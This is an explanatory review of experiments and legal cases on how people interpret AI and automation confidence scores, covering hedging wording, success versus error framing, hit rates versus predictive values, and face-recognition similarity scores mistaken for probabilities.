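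Participants said how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity given a forecast of rain, or to approve a loan given a forecast of repayment. Their decisions tracked the adjusted forecasts more closely than those that were only calibrated, and their stated trust in the system didn't change. However, the adjustment gives a false probability to anyone who reads the number correctly. Decisions that track the forecasts more closely also aren't necessarily better.

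Displayed values can even influence how people express their own uncertainty afterwards. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), participants learned to identify a type of cell and practised with an AI that displayed its predictions as probabilities. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were cautious, and another saw a corrected version that was better calibrated. When they later worked without the AI, people in the first group gave extreme probabilities less often and became better calibrated, but they became little or no better at telling the cells apart. The cautious scores helped here because they offset a habit of giving extreme answers. Overconfident scores might do the opposite, though the study didn't test that.

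### Whether feedback corrects the problem

People can learn to correct a misleading score under favourable conditions. The estimates of baseline trust and sensitivity come from an experiment by Li and Steyvers. 200 people each judged 50 times whether an AI had correctly named the more common colour in a cloud of moving dots. The two colours were in fact equally common, so the AI's score was the only useful information. Participants were told after each judgement whether they had been right.

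| Scores | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher score, more often wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People using the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first and 19% by the end. In the fitted model, their baseline trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9, while their sensitivity to the score rose. They had learned both to discount the numbers and to pay closer attention to the differences between them. People who saw reversed scores had much more trouble learning to use them. Even in the last 20 trials, 44% of this group were right no more than 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

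However, the task was unusually easy to learn. Li and Steyvers drew the scores for right and wrong answers from two distributions that hardly overlapped, so a user who knew the best cut-off could be right 97% of the time. That corresponds to an AUROC above 0.99, far higher than most of the published values Yona and colleagues surveyed. With real scores, a confident wrong answer may be a sign of overconfidence or just one of the errors a calibrated system makes, and users need many more cases to tell the difference. Li and Steyvers also note that learning would probably be harder if feedback came late or never.

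Li and colleagues tried a shorter course of feedback in a second experiment with another 126 people. They told participants before the ten practice photographs whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, gave feedback after each photograph, and reported the AI's overall accuracy at the end. About three-quarters of the people with a badly calibrated AI now described its confidence correctly.

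Their decisions hardly improved. The overconfident AI's users adopted 46% of its advice, down from 70% in the first experiment, and misuse fell from 41% to 32%. But disuse rose from 73% to 80%, and the gain in accuracy was 8.0 points, not reliably different from the earlier 7.2. The underconfident AI's users adopted about as little advice as before. The right correction was to add ten points to the AI's confidence score or subtract ten from it, and otherwise keep using the AI. Instead, people with an overconfident AI adopted less of its advice than people with a calibrated one did (46% versus 59%) and rated its predictions as less trustworthy, although both AIs were right equally often.

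The wording of the warning may have contributed to this. To illustrate overconfidence, the researchers described an AI that shows 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time. That is a gap of 20 points, but the real gap was 10. Someone who subtracted 20 points from every score would have read the overconfident AI's average as 60%. The underconfident AI displayed that same average, and its users adopted only 40% to 45% of its advice.

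## Stating the same figure as a ratio, in words, as success or as error

People often use a score poorly even when it is calibrated, perhaps partly because a percentage is hard to combine with their own judgement. A designer can state the same value as odds, as a phrase such as "fairly likely", or as a chance of error. If these changes in wording affect what people do, a new name for the score might too.

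### Ratios, raw values and confidence ratings

In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley (2019) compared several formats in a task where researchers can calculate the best possible performance. Participants judged whether images made of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange. An automated aid that was right 93% of the time gave its verdict and the strength of its evidence. In the first two experiments, this strength appeared as a raw value, a likelihood ratio or a confidence rating. In the third, it appeared in words, with or without a visual scale.

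A likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the aid's evidence would be if the image were mostly blue than if it were mostly orange. Suppose the aid's readings average 1.475 for blue images and −1.475 for orange ones, with a standard deviation of 1. A reading of 0.5 then gives a likelihood ratio of about 4.4 to 1, or an 81% chance of blue if the two colours are equally common. The reading, the ratio and the percentage carry the same information, but the reading means little to anyone who doesn't know its range. The ratio should be the easiest to combine with other evidence, because a person can multiply their own odds by it.

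Despite this, performance was similar in every format, and it was far below the ideal. The standard measure of performance in such tasks is d′ ("d-prime"), which describes how well a person or an aid tells the two colours apart:

$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

*H* is the hit rate, here the share of blue images called blue, and *F* is the false alarm rate, the share of orange images called blue. The function *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. An aid that classifies 93% of the images of each colour correctly has a d′ of 1.475 + 1.475 = 2.95, and a person who is correct about 77% of the time has a d′ of 1.5.

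The ideal user weights each source of evidence by its d′ and adds the two. If the sources make independent errors, the average totals for blue and orange images are then (d′<sub>person</sub>)² + (d′<sub>aid</sub>)² apart, and the standard deviation of the total is the square root of that same sum. Dividing the first by the second gives

$$d'_{\text{team}}=\sqrt{(d'_{\text{person}})^2+(d'_{\text{aid}})^2}$$

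For this person and this aid, the result is √(2.25 + 8.70) = 3.3, which means being right 95% of the time.

*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) compared people's performance with that of seven strategies for using an aid. The table shows some of these strategies applied to the same example.

| Strategy | Team d′ | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Settle every disagreement with a coin toss | 2.1 | 85% |
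| Side with the aid in 93% of disagreements | 2.8 | 92% |
| Always copy the aid | 2.95 | 93% |
| Make ideal use of the aid's verdict, without its strength | 3.0 | 93.5% |
| Give the aid's evidence and one's own equal weight | 3.1 | 94% |
| Make ideal use of the verdict and its strength | 3.3 | 95% |

In the 2017 experiments, people's d′ was closest to the predictions of the two least efficient strategies. It was about the same whether the aid reported the strength of its evidence or only a colour.

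The example suggests why the format mattered so little. Knowing the strength of the aid's evidence improves the ideal user's accuracy by only about 1.5 percentage points. Someone who tosses a coin after every disagreement is 8 points less accurate than someone who copies the aid. People who give the aid too little weight can therefore fix most of the problem by relying on it more, without reading the strength at all. A clearer format would help them little unless it also persuaded them to do that.

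The quality of the aid does matter. Bartlett and McCarley report in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* that aids with 85% or 96% reliability improved people's ability to discriminate.

They conclude that changing the format is unlikely to "dramatically improve" how efficiently people use an aid, which leaves room for small effects. Participants could also see the dots for themselves, so the result applies less directly to someone who has only the AI's answer and its score.

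### Words in place of numbers

People respond to the strength of a verbal statement much as they do to the size of a number. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), participants saw a geography question and only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "It is most likely", then chose whether to use the reply or look up the answer later. In every language tested, they relied more on strong expressions than on moderate or weak ones.

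A designer can translate a language model's stored confidence score into a phrase or ask the model to describe its confidence in words. The second method, however, may produce a different estimate as well as different wording. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) reports that a model answering in words wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of situations designed to be uncertain. When it gave a number, the rate was 80%, because it chose 5, the value for "certain", in nearly every situation.

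*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that rewording a numerical request for confidence, without changing its meaning, could change a model's score for the same answer. Some changes were large enough to alter decisions that depended on a cut-off. Researchers comparing how people read numbers and words therefore have to translate one stored value into both forms. If they ask the model twice, any difference in people's behaviour may come from a change in the model's reported confidence.

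Where the display places the uncertainty also matters. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty shown for individual tokens (words or parts of words), for relations within the answer, and for the answer as a whole. Token-level uncertainty made people agree with the AI more often overall but no better at detecting its errors. Relation-level uncertainty made them click fewer links and search the web less, though they didn't agree with the AI more. Both relation-level and answer-level uncertainty lowered people's confidence in their own final answers. These displays differ in the information they give as well as in their form, so the study compared more than wording. The relation-level result does show that a display can reduce checking without changing agreement, an effect researchers would miss if they recorded only acceptances.

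### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, compared two ways of expressing the same doubt. They asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source, including the internet. Most participants also saw replies from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight.

One group saw replies that began with a plain "Yes" or "No". In a second group, half the replies began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In a third, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so they were unrelated to whether the reply was right.

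| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 104 | 92 | 94 | 114 |
| Same final answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Correct final answer | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Willingness to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

First-person hedges lowered agreement by 6 percentage points and raised accuracy by 9 compared with no hedges, and both changes were statistically significant. Impersonal hedges lowered agreement by 3 points and raised accuracy by 4, but neither change was significant. Kim and colleagues conclude that the exact wording matters.

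That conclusion should be treated with caution, because finding a significant effect for one hedge but not the other doesn't show that the two hedges differ. The direct comparison between them is also the closest parallel to a relabelling experiment, since both groups saw doubt expressed equally often. It found no reliable difference in agreement or accuracy. With about 740 judgements per group, the 2.8-point gap in agreement has a margin of error of at least ±4 points. However, participants were reliably less willing to use the system with first-person hedges than with the other wording.

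Kim and colleagues also compared replies with and without a hedge within each group. Subtracting their accuracy figures from 100% gives the two error rates.

| | First-person: no hedge | First-person: hedge | Impersonal: no hedge | Impersonal: hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False accept rate | 56.4% | 48.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% |
| False reject rate | 7.8% | 10.8% | 5.2% | 16.9% |

The impersonal hedge made the larger difference in this comparison. Agreement was 84.7% without it and 70.9% with it, while for the first-person hedge agreement was 79.5% without and 73.4% with. One explanation is that "I'm not sure" made people warier of the whole system. The first-person group accepted 56% of the wrong replies that carried no hedge, while the group that never saw a hedge accepted 67% of wrong replies, though this breakdown by right and wrong replies was exploratory and the estimates are imprecise.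 Greater wariness would also fit the first-person group's lower willingness to use the system.

The gain in accuracy depended on the AI being wrong half the time and on people being able to research the questions themselves. People with no AI were the most accurate. If the AI were right nine times in ten and still hedged at random, most of the extra answers people rejected would be correct. A real system should do better if it hedges more often when it is wrong.

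The most relevant result for score names is how people answered a final question about why the system expressed uncertainty. In the first-person group, 20.7% blamed the limits of the AI, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group. The impersonal group was more likely to mention conflicting information or a hard question (51.5% against 41.3%). With groups of this size, a gap like that between 20.7% and 7.4% would arise by chance only about one time in a hundred. The wording apparently changed what people thought the uncertainty was about, as a score name might, but did not detectably change how often they followed the AI.

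A hedge can also make people more willing to rely on a system. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) studied 51 gig drivers, who carry passengers or deliver food through apps such as Uber. The drivers used a tool that recommended working hours and estimated what they would earn. Two of its four versions gave the same kind of ranges with different wording. One used the words "it is estimated that you will earn", and the other gave what "a driver following this schedule will earn" on average.

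Chen and colleagues call the second sentence hedged, and report that hedging made drivers more willing to rely on the tool even when their trust was low. When a week goes badly, drivers may find it easier to forgive an average for drivers in general than a personal forecast. The two results are compatible because the hedged sentence, unlike "I'm not sure", doesn't cast doubt on the tool. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study tested four versions with only 51 drivers.

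### Rating a value as good or poor

Adding words to a figure can change decisions considerably. In *Bringing meaning to numbers*, Peters, Dieckmann and colleagues (2009) asked people to judge or choose hospitals and health-insurance plans from figures on cost and quality. Some participants saw only the figures, while others also saw lines dividing the scale into categories such as "poor", "fair" and "good".

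According to Medical Xpress's *Picking quality health care* (2009), 54% of participants chose a higher-quality insurance plan when the display included the categories, compared with 39% when it didn't. Among older adults, the shares were 54% and 35%. The four studies included 811 people, 207 of them aged 65 or over. If half of this older group saw each display, the 19-point gap has a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 32 points.

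The categories most helped people who were less comfortable with numbers. With the categories, these participants also relied less on their passing mood, which had nothing to do with a plan's quality. People didn't seem to process the quality figures more deeply, since they remembered them about equally well with or without the categories. In a reaction-time test, feelings came to mind more readily than thoughts when the categories were present. Peters and colleagues suggest that the words worked partly by giving people a feeling about each figure.

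A name states what a number measures and stays the same whether the number is 20 or 90, while a rating states how good a particular value is and changes with it. A rating can also add information that the number doesn't contain. For example, medical experts consider a pneumonia survival rate of 93% only "fair", although it sounds high, because a "good" rate is between 95% and 98%. Adding "fair" to the 93% therefore tells readers something about other hospitals, while changing "survival rate" to "share of patients who survived" would add no information.

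*“R” you getting this?*, a study of how the public understands the reproduction number of an infectious disease, distinguishes labels that describe magnitude ("this is a low risk") from labels that describe consequences ("this is good"). For a confidence score, "high" would describe magnitude and "good enough to act on" would describe consequences.

The second kind depends on what the user stands to lose. If *a* is the cost of accepting a wrong answer and *r* is the cost of rejecting a right one, the ideal user accepts an answer only when its probability of being right is above

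$$\frac{a}{a+r}$$

The cut-off is 50% when a wrong acceptance and a wrong rejection are equally harmful, and 90% when a wrong acceptance is nine times as harmful. A calibrated score of 80% is high enough for a user whose cut-off is 50% but too low for one whose cut-off is 90%, so no single rating of 80% suits both. Hospital ratings avoid some of this difficulty because they compare each hospital with a standard set by experts.

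The lines between categories may have their own effect. Slides by Peters (National Cancer Institute, 2020) reproduce a table that divides health plans' member satisfaction scores into categories at 60, 70 and 80. Plans that scored 71 and 78 were both labelled "good", while one that scored 68 was "fair". *Categorization of Continuous Attributes* argues that dividing a scale in this way changes people's preferences even when they know the categories carry little information. It examines categories imposed by a third party and categories produced at random.

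The same could happen if a designer replaced percentages with "high", "medium" and "low" confidence. If "high" started at 70%, an answer scored 71% would have the same label as one scored 99%, but a different label from one scored 69%. Some users would accept the 71% answer because of its label. Others who would have accepted only the 99% answer could no longer identify it.

In *Making sense of uncertainty*, Dieckmann, Peters and colleagues (2012) labelled uncertainty itself as "High" or "Low". The labels drew attention to uncertainty that people might have overlooked in a complicated numerical display. But people who saw numerical ranges were better at answering questions about a specific possible outcome, and some participants gave the labels so much weight that their choices conflicted with their stated values. If both are available, showing the number beside the label at least keeps the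 information that the label leaves out.

### Success and error

Stating scores as chances of error instead of chances of success can make the difference between two of them look larger. AHRQ's *Framing Health Care Quality Scores as Positive or Negative*, guidance from a US health agency, uses the example of a hospital that can report either the percentage of heart-bypass patients who died within 30 days or the percentage who didn't. Survival rates of 96% and 98% at two hospitals look almost equal, but the death rate at the first is twice that at the second. Similarly, restating AI confidence scores of 96% and 98% as "4% chance of error" and "2% chance of error" could plausibly make people distinguish between them more sharply.

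In *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested positive and negative descriptions of a simulated self-driving car. Thirty people each completed 16 short drives in fog. As the car approached a junction, it suggested braking or going straight, and the participant had seven seconds to choose. Its suggestions were right 100%, 75% or 50% of the time, depending on the group.

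Before each drive, the screen described the system's reliability in words. For the 75% system, the positive wording was "a relatively high chance of driving task success" and the negative wording was "a relatively low chance of driving task failure". Every participant saw both wordings, and the researchers told them that each drive used a different system.

The framing had no significant effect on compliance with the suggestion, response time or success at the junction. Average trust was slightly higher after the negative description, at 3.56 out of 5 compared with 3.47 (p = 0.092). The opposite would be expected if mentioning failure made people wary.

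This null result is also imprecise. People who used the 100% system followed every suggestion, so the wording could not have changed their compliance much in practice. The published percentages for the other two groups imply that participants followed 104 of 160 suggestions after a negative description and 101 of 160 after a positive one. The difference is 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −9 to +12 if the judgements are treated as independent.

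The participants also had good reason to ignore the description, because they could see the road. They followed the 75% system's suggestions 76% of the time and the 50% system's 52% of the time, and they made the right choice on 98% of all drives. They evidently followed most of the right suggestions and overruled most of the wrong ones. As with the shoppers who tasted the beef, the label mattered little when people had direct evidence. The experiment didn't test how people would respond to "30% chance of error" beside an answer they couldn't check.

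Messages about the harm an aid can do have had larger effects, but only when they also included instructions. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, trained people without medical experience to search mammograms (breast X-rays) for cancer. A computer aid marked suspicious areas with a red box. When the box was in the wrong place, people missed more cancers and raised more false alarms.

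In the first experiment, 20 people read that the boxes "greatly help people find a cancer", and another 20 read that the boxes were likely to make them miss one "if it is incorrectly used". The two groups made similar numbers of errors.

The second experiment used 40 new participants and stronger messages. One group read that the boxes had accurately predicted where cancers were and that participants should use them. The other group read that the boxes were often incorrect and was told, "Please IGNORE the CAD cues and DO NOT use them" (CAD stands for computer-aided detection). When the box was wrong, the second group missed fewer cancers (by 0.69 standard deviations) and raised fewer false alarms (by 0.72). When the box was right, the groups missed similar numbers of cancers.

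A third experiment repeated the strong messages with cancers in only 10% of the images. The group told to ignore the boxes again raised fewer false alarms (by 0.96 standard deviations) when a box was wrong, but did not reliably miss fewer cancers.

The first experiment could have missed an effect as large as those in the second, because an experiment with 20 people in each group would detect a true difference of 0.7 standard deviations only a little more than half the time. The results therefore don't establish that a mild message, unlike a strong one, has no effect.

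Besides changing the emphasis, the stronger messages made a new claim about how often the boxes were wrong and told people what to do. The claim was true, because the trials were designed so that 43% of the boxes in the second experiment and 80% in the third did not mark a cancer. Every group received a message, so some of the difference may have come from encouraging one group to use the boxes rather than from warning the other. People in both groups still made more errors when a box was wrong, which suggests that they found the boxes hard to ignore even after an explicit instruction.

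### Comparing the effects

These experiments measured different outcomes, so their results can't be averaged. One useful way to group them is by whether a reader who understood the original display could have worked out the new wording from it.

| Change | People | Does it add information? | Difference in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, but" on half the replies, compared with no hedges (Kim and colleagues) | 196 | Yes, an apparent doubt | 6 points less agreement, 9 points more accuracy |
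| "It's not clear" in place of "I'm not sure" (Kim and colleagues) | 186 | Very little | 3 points more agreement, not significant |
| Rated categories added to quality figures (Peters and colleagues) | 811 in four studies | Yes, a standard of comparison | 15 to 19 points more choices of a higher-quality plan |
| Chance of failure in place of chance of success (Li, Ye and colleagues) | 30 | No | About 1 point more compliance across all drives, not significant |
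| Mild message about harm in place of one about benefit (Kunar and Watson) | 40 | Yes, a different fact | No reliable difference in errors |
| "Ignore" in place of "use", with stronger claims (Kunar and Watson) | 40, then 39 | Yes, including an instruction | 0.7 to 1.0 standard deviations fewer false alarms when the aid was wrong |

People's behaviour changed clearly only when the wording gave them something new, whether a reason to doubt an answer, an expert's standard or an instruction. When the new wording added little or nothing, the differences were small, as between the formats in the dot experiments. A new score name may or may not add something. People would probably learn nothing new if "certainty" replaced "confidence", but an attentive reader would learn from "accuracy of the description" that the number doesn't directly measure whether the answer is right.

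Even so, these experiments could easily have missed an effect of a few points from only restating the same figure. The hedges also changed people's willingness to use the system by almost half a point on a five-point scale. Kim and colleagues required everyone to complete all eight questions. Outside an experiment, people who don't want to use a system can stop, so a wording that had no visible effect on agreement could still affect how many people use the system.

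## When a different name means a different quantity

Replacing "confidence" with "certainty" changes only the words, because both names can be true of the same number. A designer can also replace the number with one that measures something else and has a similar-sounding name. "Accuracy: 95%" beside an alarm could mean the share of all verdicts that are right, the share of real threats that set off an alarm, or the share of alarms that turn out to be real. For a single aid, the last two can differ by a factor of six, so putting the name of one on the value of the other makes the display false. (Some names in the relabelling experiment by He and colleagues differed in this way, since confidence in an explanation isn't confidence in an answer.)

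### Hit rate and predictive value

Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, illustrate the difference with an aid that screens bags at an airport. The aid raises an alarm for 95% of bags that contain a threat (its hit rate) and stays silent for 95% of harmless bags (its correct rejection rate). Threats occur in 1% of bags. An officer who hears an alarm needs to know its predictive value, which is the probability that the bag contains a threat.

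Counting 10,000 bags gives the answer. The second column repeats the count for an airport where 20% of bags contain a threat.

| | Threats in 1% of bags | Threats in 20% of bags |
|---|---|---|
| Bags with a threat | 100 | 2,000 |
| Real alarms | 95 | 1,900 |
| False alarms | 495 | 400 |
| Alarms that are real | 16% | 83% |
| Silences that are right | 99.9% | 98.7% |
| All verdicts that are right | 95% | 95% |

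At the first airport, the aid gives a false alarm for only one harmless bag in twenty, but there are so many harmless bags that false alarms outnumber real ones by five to one. The general formula is Bayes' rule, with *h* for the hit rate, *c* for the correct rejection rate and *b* for the base rate, the share of bags that contain a threat:

$$P(\text{threat}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{hb}{hb+(1-c)(1-b)}$$

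An alarm from this aid multiplies the odds of a threat by 0.95/0.05, or 19. Odds of 1 to 99 become 19 to 99, and odds of 1 to 4 become 19 to 4. The predictive value of an alarm equals the 95% hit rate only if the odds start at 1 to 1, with a threat in half of all bags. An experiment with that mix of bags would show no harm from confusing the hit rate with the predictive value, even if the confusion caused serious errors at a real airport.

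### What people do with each measure

Du and colleagues tested how people use these measures. Sixty participants steered a simulated swarm of drones with a joystick while checking the drones' photographs for a threat, which was a person. In each ten-second trial, they could earn up to 10 points for steering and up to 5 for reporting a threat when there was one or making no report when there wasn't. The photographs were on a separate screen, so checking them took time away from steering. A detector raised an alarm when it registered a threat, and participants could follow it or check the photographs themselves.

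Everyone completed 50 trials with a less reliable detector and 50 with a more reliable one, and 30% of trials contained a threat. One group saw each detector's overall success rate, another saw its predictive values for alarms and for silences, and the third saw its hit rate and correct rejection rate. For the less reliable detector, the overall success rate was 74%, the predictive values were 54% for alarms and 92% for silences, the hit rate was 87%, and the correct rejection rate was 69%.

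The choice of measure mattered most when the detector was silent. The table lists the six conditions by the percentage that participants could have applied to a silence.

| Percentage shown | What it measured | Detector | Silences that were right | Silences left unchecked | Points per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | Correct rejection rate | Less reliable | 92% | 38% | 9.9 |
| 74% | Overall success rate | Less reliable | 92% | 47% | 10.6 |
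| 89% | Correct rejection rate | More reliable | 97% | 60% | 11.4 |
| 90% | Overall success rate | More reliable | 97% | 80% | 12.2 |
| 92% | Predictive value | Less reliable | 92% | 84% | 11.0 |
| 97% | Predictive value | More reliable | 97% | 91% | 12.2 |

People who saw the hit and correct rejection rates checked far more silences than they needed to and scored reliably lower than either other group. All three groups detected threats about equally well, so the lost points came from steering. The groups' trust ratings didn't differ reliably, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have shown the effect.

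Du and colleagues explain the results by two properties of a measure. A measure is granular if it gives separate figures for separate situations, here alarms and silences. It is direct if people can act on it without combining it with anything else. Predictive values are both. The overall success rate is direct but gives one figure for both situations. The hit and correct rejection rates are granular, but people also need the base rate to act on them. People scored about as many points with the overall success rate as with the predictive values, so directness seems to have mattered more than granularity in this task.

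The table suggests a simpler explanation of the same behaviour, which is that people took any percentage as the chance that the detector was right. The share of silences they left unchecked rises with the printed percentage in every row, whatever the percentage measured. People who saw 92% for the less reliable detector left slightly more silences unchecked than people who saw 90% for the more reliable one, even though the less reliable detector's silences were wrong more often.

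The pattern isn't conclusive. Within each group the better detector had the higher figure, so part of the order is unsurprising. The rows for 89% and 90% also fit poorly, because they describe the same detector with almost the same number but differ by 20 points in behaviour. The published standard errors give that difference a 95% interval from about −1 to +40 points, so it could be noise. It could also mean that some participants understood that a correct rejection rate wasn't the information they needed and decided to look for themselves.

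Du and colleagues judge each group against the predictive values, arguing that someone told that 92% of silences are right should leave about 92% of them unchecked. That standard is questionable. Nobody knows in advance which silences are wrong, so the best policy is to check all of them or none, depending on whether the average gain justifies checking. After a silence from the less reliable detector, checking could gain at most 0.4 points on average (an 8% chance of saving 5 points). After one of its alarms, 46% of which were false, checking could gain up to 2.3 points. Checking alarms and leaving silences unchecked was therefore a sensible policy, and the group shown predictive values came closest to it. With the less reliable detector, they followed only 18% of alarms without checking, compared with 32% and 33% in the other groups, though the differences for alarms weren't statistically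 significant.

If people read any percentage as the chance that an output is right, they will misread a hit rate, or a score for something other than the answer, whatever it is called. The designer would have to display a different number. A calibrated confidence score is the right kind of number because it is a predictive value for a single answer, but it also depends on the base rate. A score calibrated on a test set in which half the bags contain threats will be far too high for alarms at an airport where 1% do.

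### A percentage of what?

A correct name can still leave out what the percentage counts. For *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (2005), Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked 750 people in five cities what that forecast means. Meteorologists mean that it will rain on three out of ten days like tomorrow. About two-thirds of respondents in New York chose this reading, but only a fifth to a third did in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan. The most common answer in the European cities was that it would rain for 30% of the time tomorrow, and the next most common was that it would rain in 30% of the region. In *20% chance of rain, 100% chance of innumeracy*, Begley reports that the main researcher on a later study of 450 American college students concluded that only about half of people know what such a forecast refers to.

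Gigerenzer and colleagues trace the confusion to a missing reference class, the set of events to which a percentage refers. In their example, a psychiatrist told patients they had a 30–50% chance of sexual problems from the antidepressant Prozac. He meant that three to five of every ten patients would have problems, but many patients thought something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters. They seemed more at ease when he began describing the risk as the number of patients affected.

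Misunderstanding the forecast had much less effect on what people said they would do. Gigerenzer and colleagues also asked how high the chance of rain would have to be before people would take an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average was 56% among those who chose the meteorologists' reading, 54% among those who thought the forecast referred to time and 51% among those who thought it referred to region. People who have often heard a forecast and then seen the weather may learn when to take an umbrella without knowing what the numbers mean. People can't learn this way if an AI system is unfamiliar or they never find out about its errors.

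A label of "40% AI" from a detector of AI-written text could mean that the detector attributes 40% of a student's sentences to a machine, or that there is a 40% chance that a machine wrote the whole essay. A teacher who misreads the first as the second would suspect the student of submitting an entirely machine-written essay, when the detector had attributed only some of the sentences to a machine.

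A detector's published accuracy also differs from the chance that a flagged essay is machine-written. A hypothetical detector might flag 90% of machine-written essays and 2% of human-written ones. If machines wrote half the essays, 98% of flagged essays would be machine-written, but if they wrote 5%, only 70% would be, and three in ten accusations would be false. A teacher could easily take "98% accurate on human writing" to mean that a flagged student is almost certainly guilty.

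### Similarity scores in face recognition

Two lawsuits in the United States describe what can happen when police treat a face-recognition score as the probability of an identification. Both accounts are the plaintiffs' allegations.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) describes in its *First Amended Complaint* (2026) how police arrested Robert Dillon in 2024 on suspicion of trying to lure a child from a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. Dillon lived more than 300 miles away and said he had never visited the city. A sergeant had run images of the suspect through a face-recognition program, and the investigator noted "a 93% match on facial features". The same words appeared in the application for an arrest warrant, which a judge signed. Prosecutors later dropped the charges, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), which reports that 15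 people in the United States are known to have been wrongfully arrested in this way.

The 93% was a similarity score, not the probability that Dillon was the suspect. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) explains that a program converts each face into a set of numbers, called a template, and compares two templates to produce the score. Developers often scale the score to run from 0 to 1, which makes it look like a probability, but the scale is only a convention. Slides by Grother, a researcher at the US standards institute NIST (*Face Recognition*, 2026), give an example score of 3.142 and list "comparison score" and "distance" as other names for the same output.

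Other slides from NIST show a search that returned five candidates with scores of 0.82, 0.44, 0.38, 0.32 and 0.30. The scores add up to 2.26, so they can't be the probabilities that each candidate is the person in the photograph. Those probabilities could add up to at most 1, because at most one of five different people can be that person.

The probability that a match is correct depends on how many photographs the program searched and whether the right person was among them. As a made-up example, suppose that two photographs of the same person score 93 or higher 90% of the time, and that photographs of two different people do so once in a million comparisons. In a search of 1,000 photographs that include the suspect, a match at that level is almost certainly correct. Florida's police database held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, according to the ACLU complaint. A search of that many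 would return about 38 photographs of other people, so each match would have only about a 2% chance of being correct even if the suspect were in the database. If the suspect weren't, every match would be wrong.

Good test results don't remove this problem. The National Academies reported that, given good photographs, the best programs of 2023 could search mugshots of 12 million people and return the correct entry 99.9% of the time. This hit rate covers only searches for people who are in the database, so it doesn't give the chance that a returned face is the right one when the person may not be there. It also depends on good photographs, and the complaint alleges that the images in Dillon's case were probably photographs of a computer screen showing surveillance footage, with the face partly in shadow and turned away from the camera.

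Police also had evidence from a restaurant manager, who picked Dillon's photograph out of six and wrote that she was "100% percent sure". But a program that searches for similar faces tends to return someone who looks like the suspect, and the other five photographs were of people chosen to resemble Dillon. Treating the manager's choice as independent confirmation of the program's therefore counted much of the same resemblance twice.

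The other case began at a casino in Reno, Nevada, in 2023. According to Keyser-Cooper's *Complaint* (2025), filed on behalf of Jason Killinger, security staff told a police officer that their software had found a "100 percent match" between Killinger and a man they had barred. Killinger had shown a driver's licence in his own name. The two men's licences gave different heights, eye colours and birth dates, and a records check found both valid. The officer suggested that Killinger had a contact at the licensing office and arrested him. Fingerprints taken at the jail confirmed who he was.

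No contrary evidence can lower a probability of 100%, because it corresponds to infinite odds. An officer who took the figure literally would have had to explain away the licence, and the remark about a contact does that. But the officer also said that he "kinda believed" Killinger, so he may not have taken the figure literally. He may also have acted out of habit. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that he said he had made such arrests up to hundreds of times, following department policy.

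Neither case can show whether another score name would have changed the outcome. "Match" is misleading because it suggests that the program has identified someone. "Similarity score: 93" might have prompted more questions, or it might have led to the same arrests.

*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) gives some reason to doubt that people simply read similarity scores as probabilities. The researchers showed 149 members of the public a photograph of a robber and three possible matches, all presumably innocent. Each had a "biometric confidence score" of 98, 90 or 84, assigned at random. They told participants that a higher score meant the program had rated the face as more similar.

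The scores changed how similar the faces looked to people. On a seven-point scale, the average similarity rating was 4.2 for the candidate with a score of 98, 3.6 for the one with 90 and 3.2 for the one with 84. Yet of the 110 people who accused one of the three, 34.5% chose the candidate with the highest score and 33.6% chose the one with the lowest. If they had believed that one man was 98% likely to be the right one and another 84% likely, they should have favoured the first.

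The study could have missed a moderate preference, because the 34.5% has a margin of error of about 9 points. All three scores were high, so someone who accepts anything above a cut-off would have found every candidate acceptable. Most participants also did badly on an attention check. Only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes on six statements about what they had seen.

### Whether precise names help trained users

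The evidence so far comes mostly from people without special training. A precise name could still help someone who knows the difference between a similarity score and a probability. An analyst who sees "similarity score: 93" knows to ask how often different people score that high and how large the database was. An analyst who sees "confidence: 93%" has reason to treat it as odds of about 13 to 1 that the match is right. Evidence of 9 to 1 against the match would then still leave a 60% chance that it was right. If the true chance before that evidence were 2%, the same evidence would reduce it to 0.2%. The analyst would reason correctly in both cases, so the error would come only from the wrong name.

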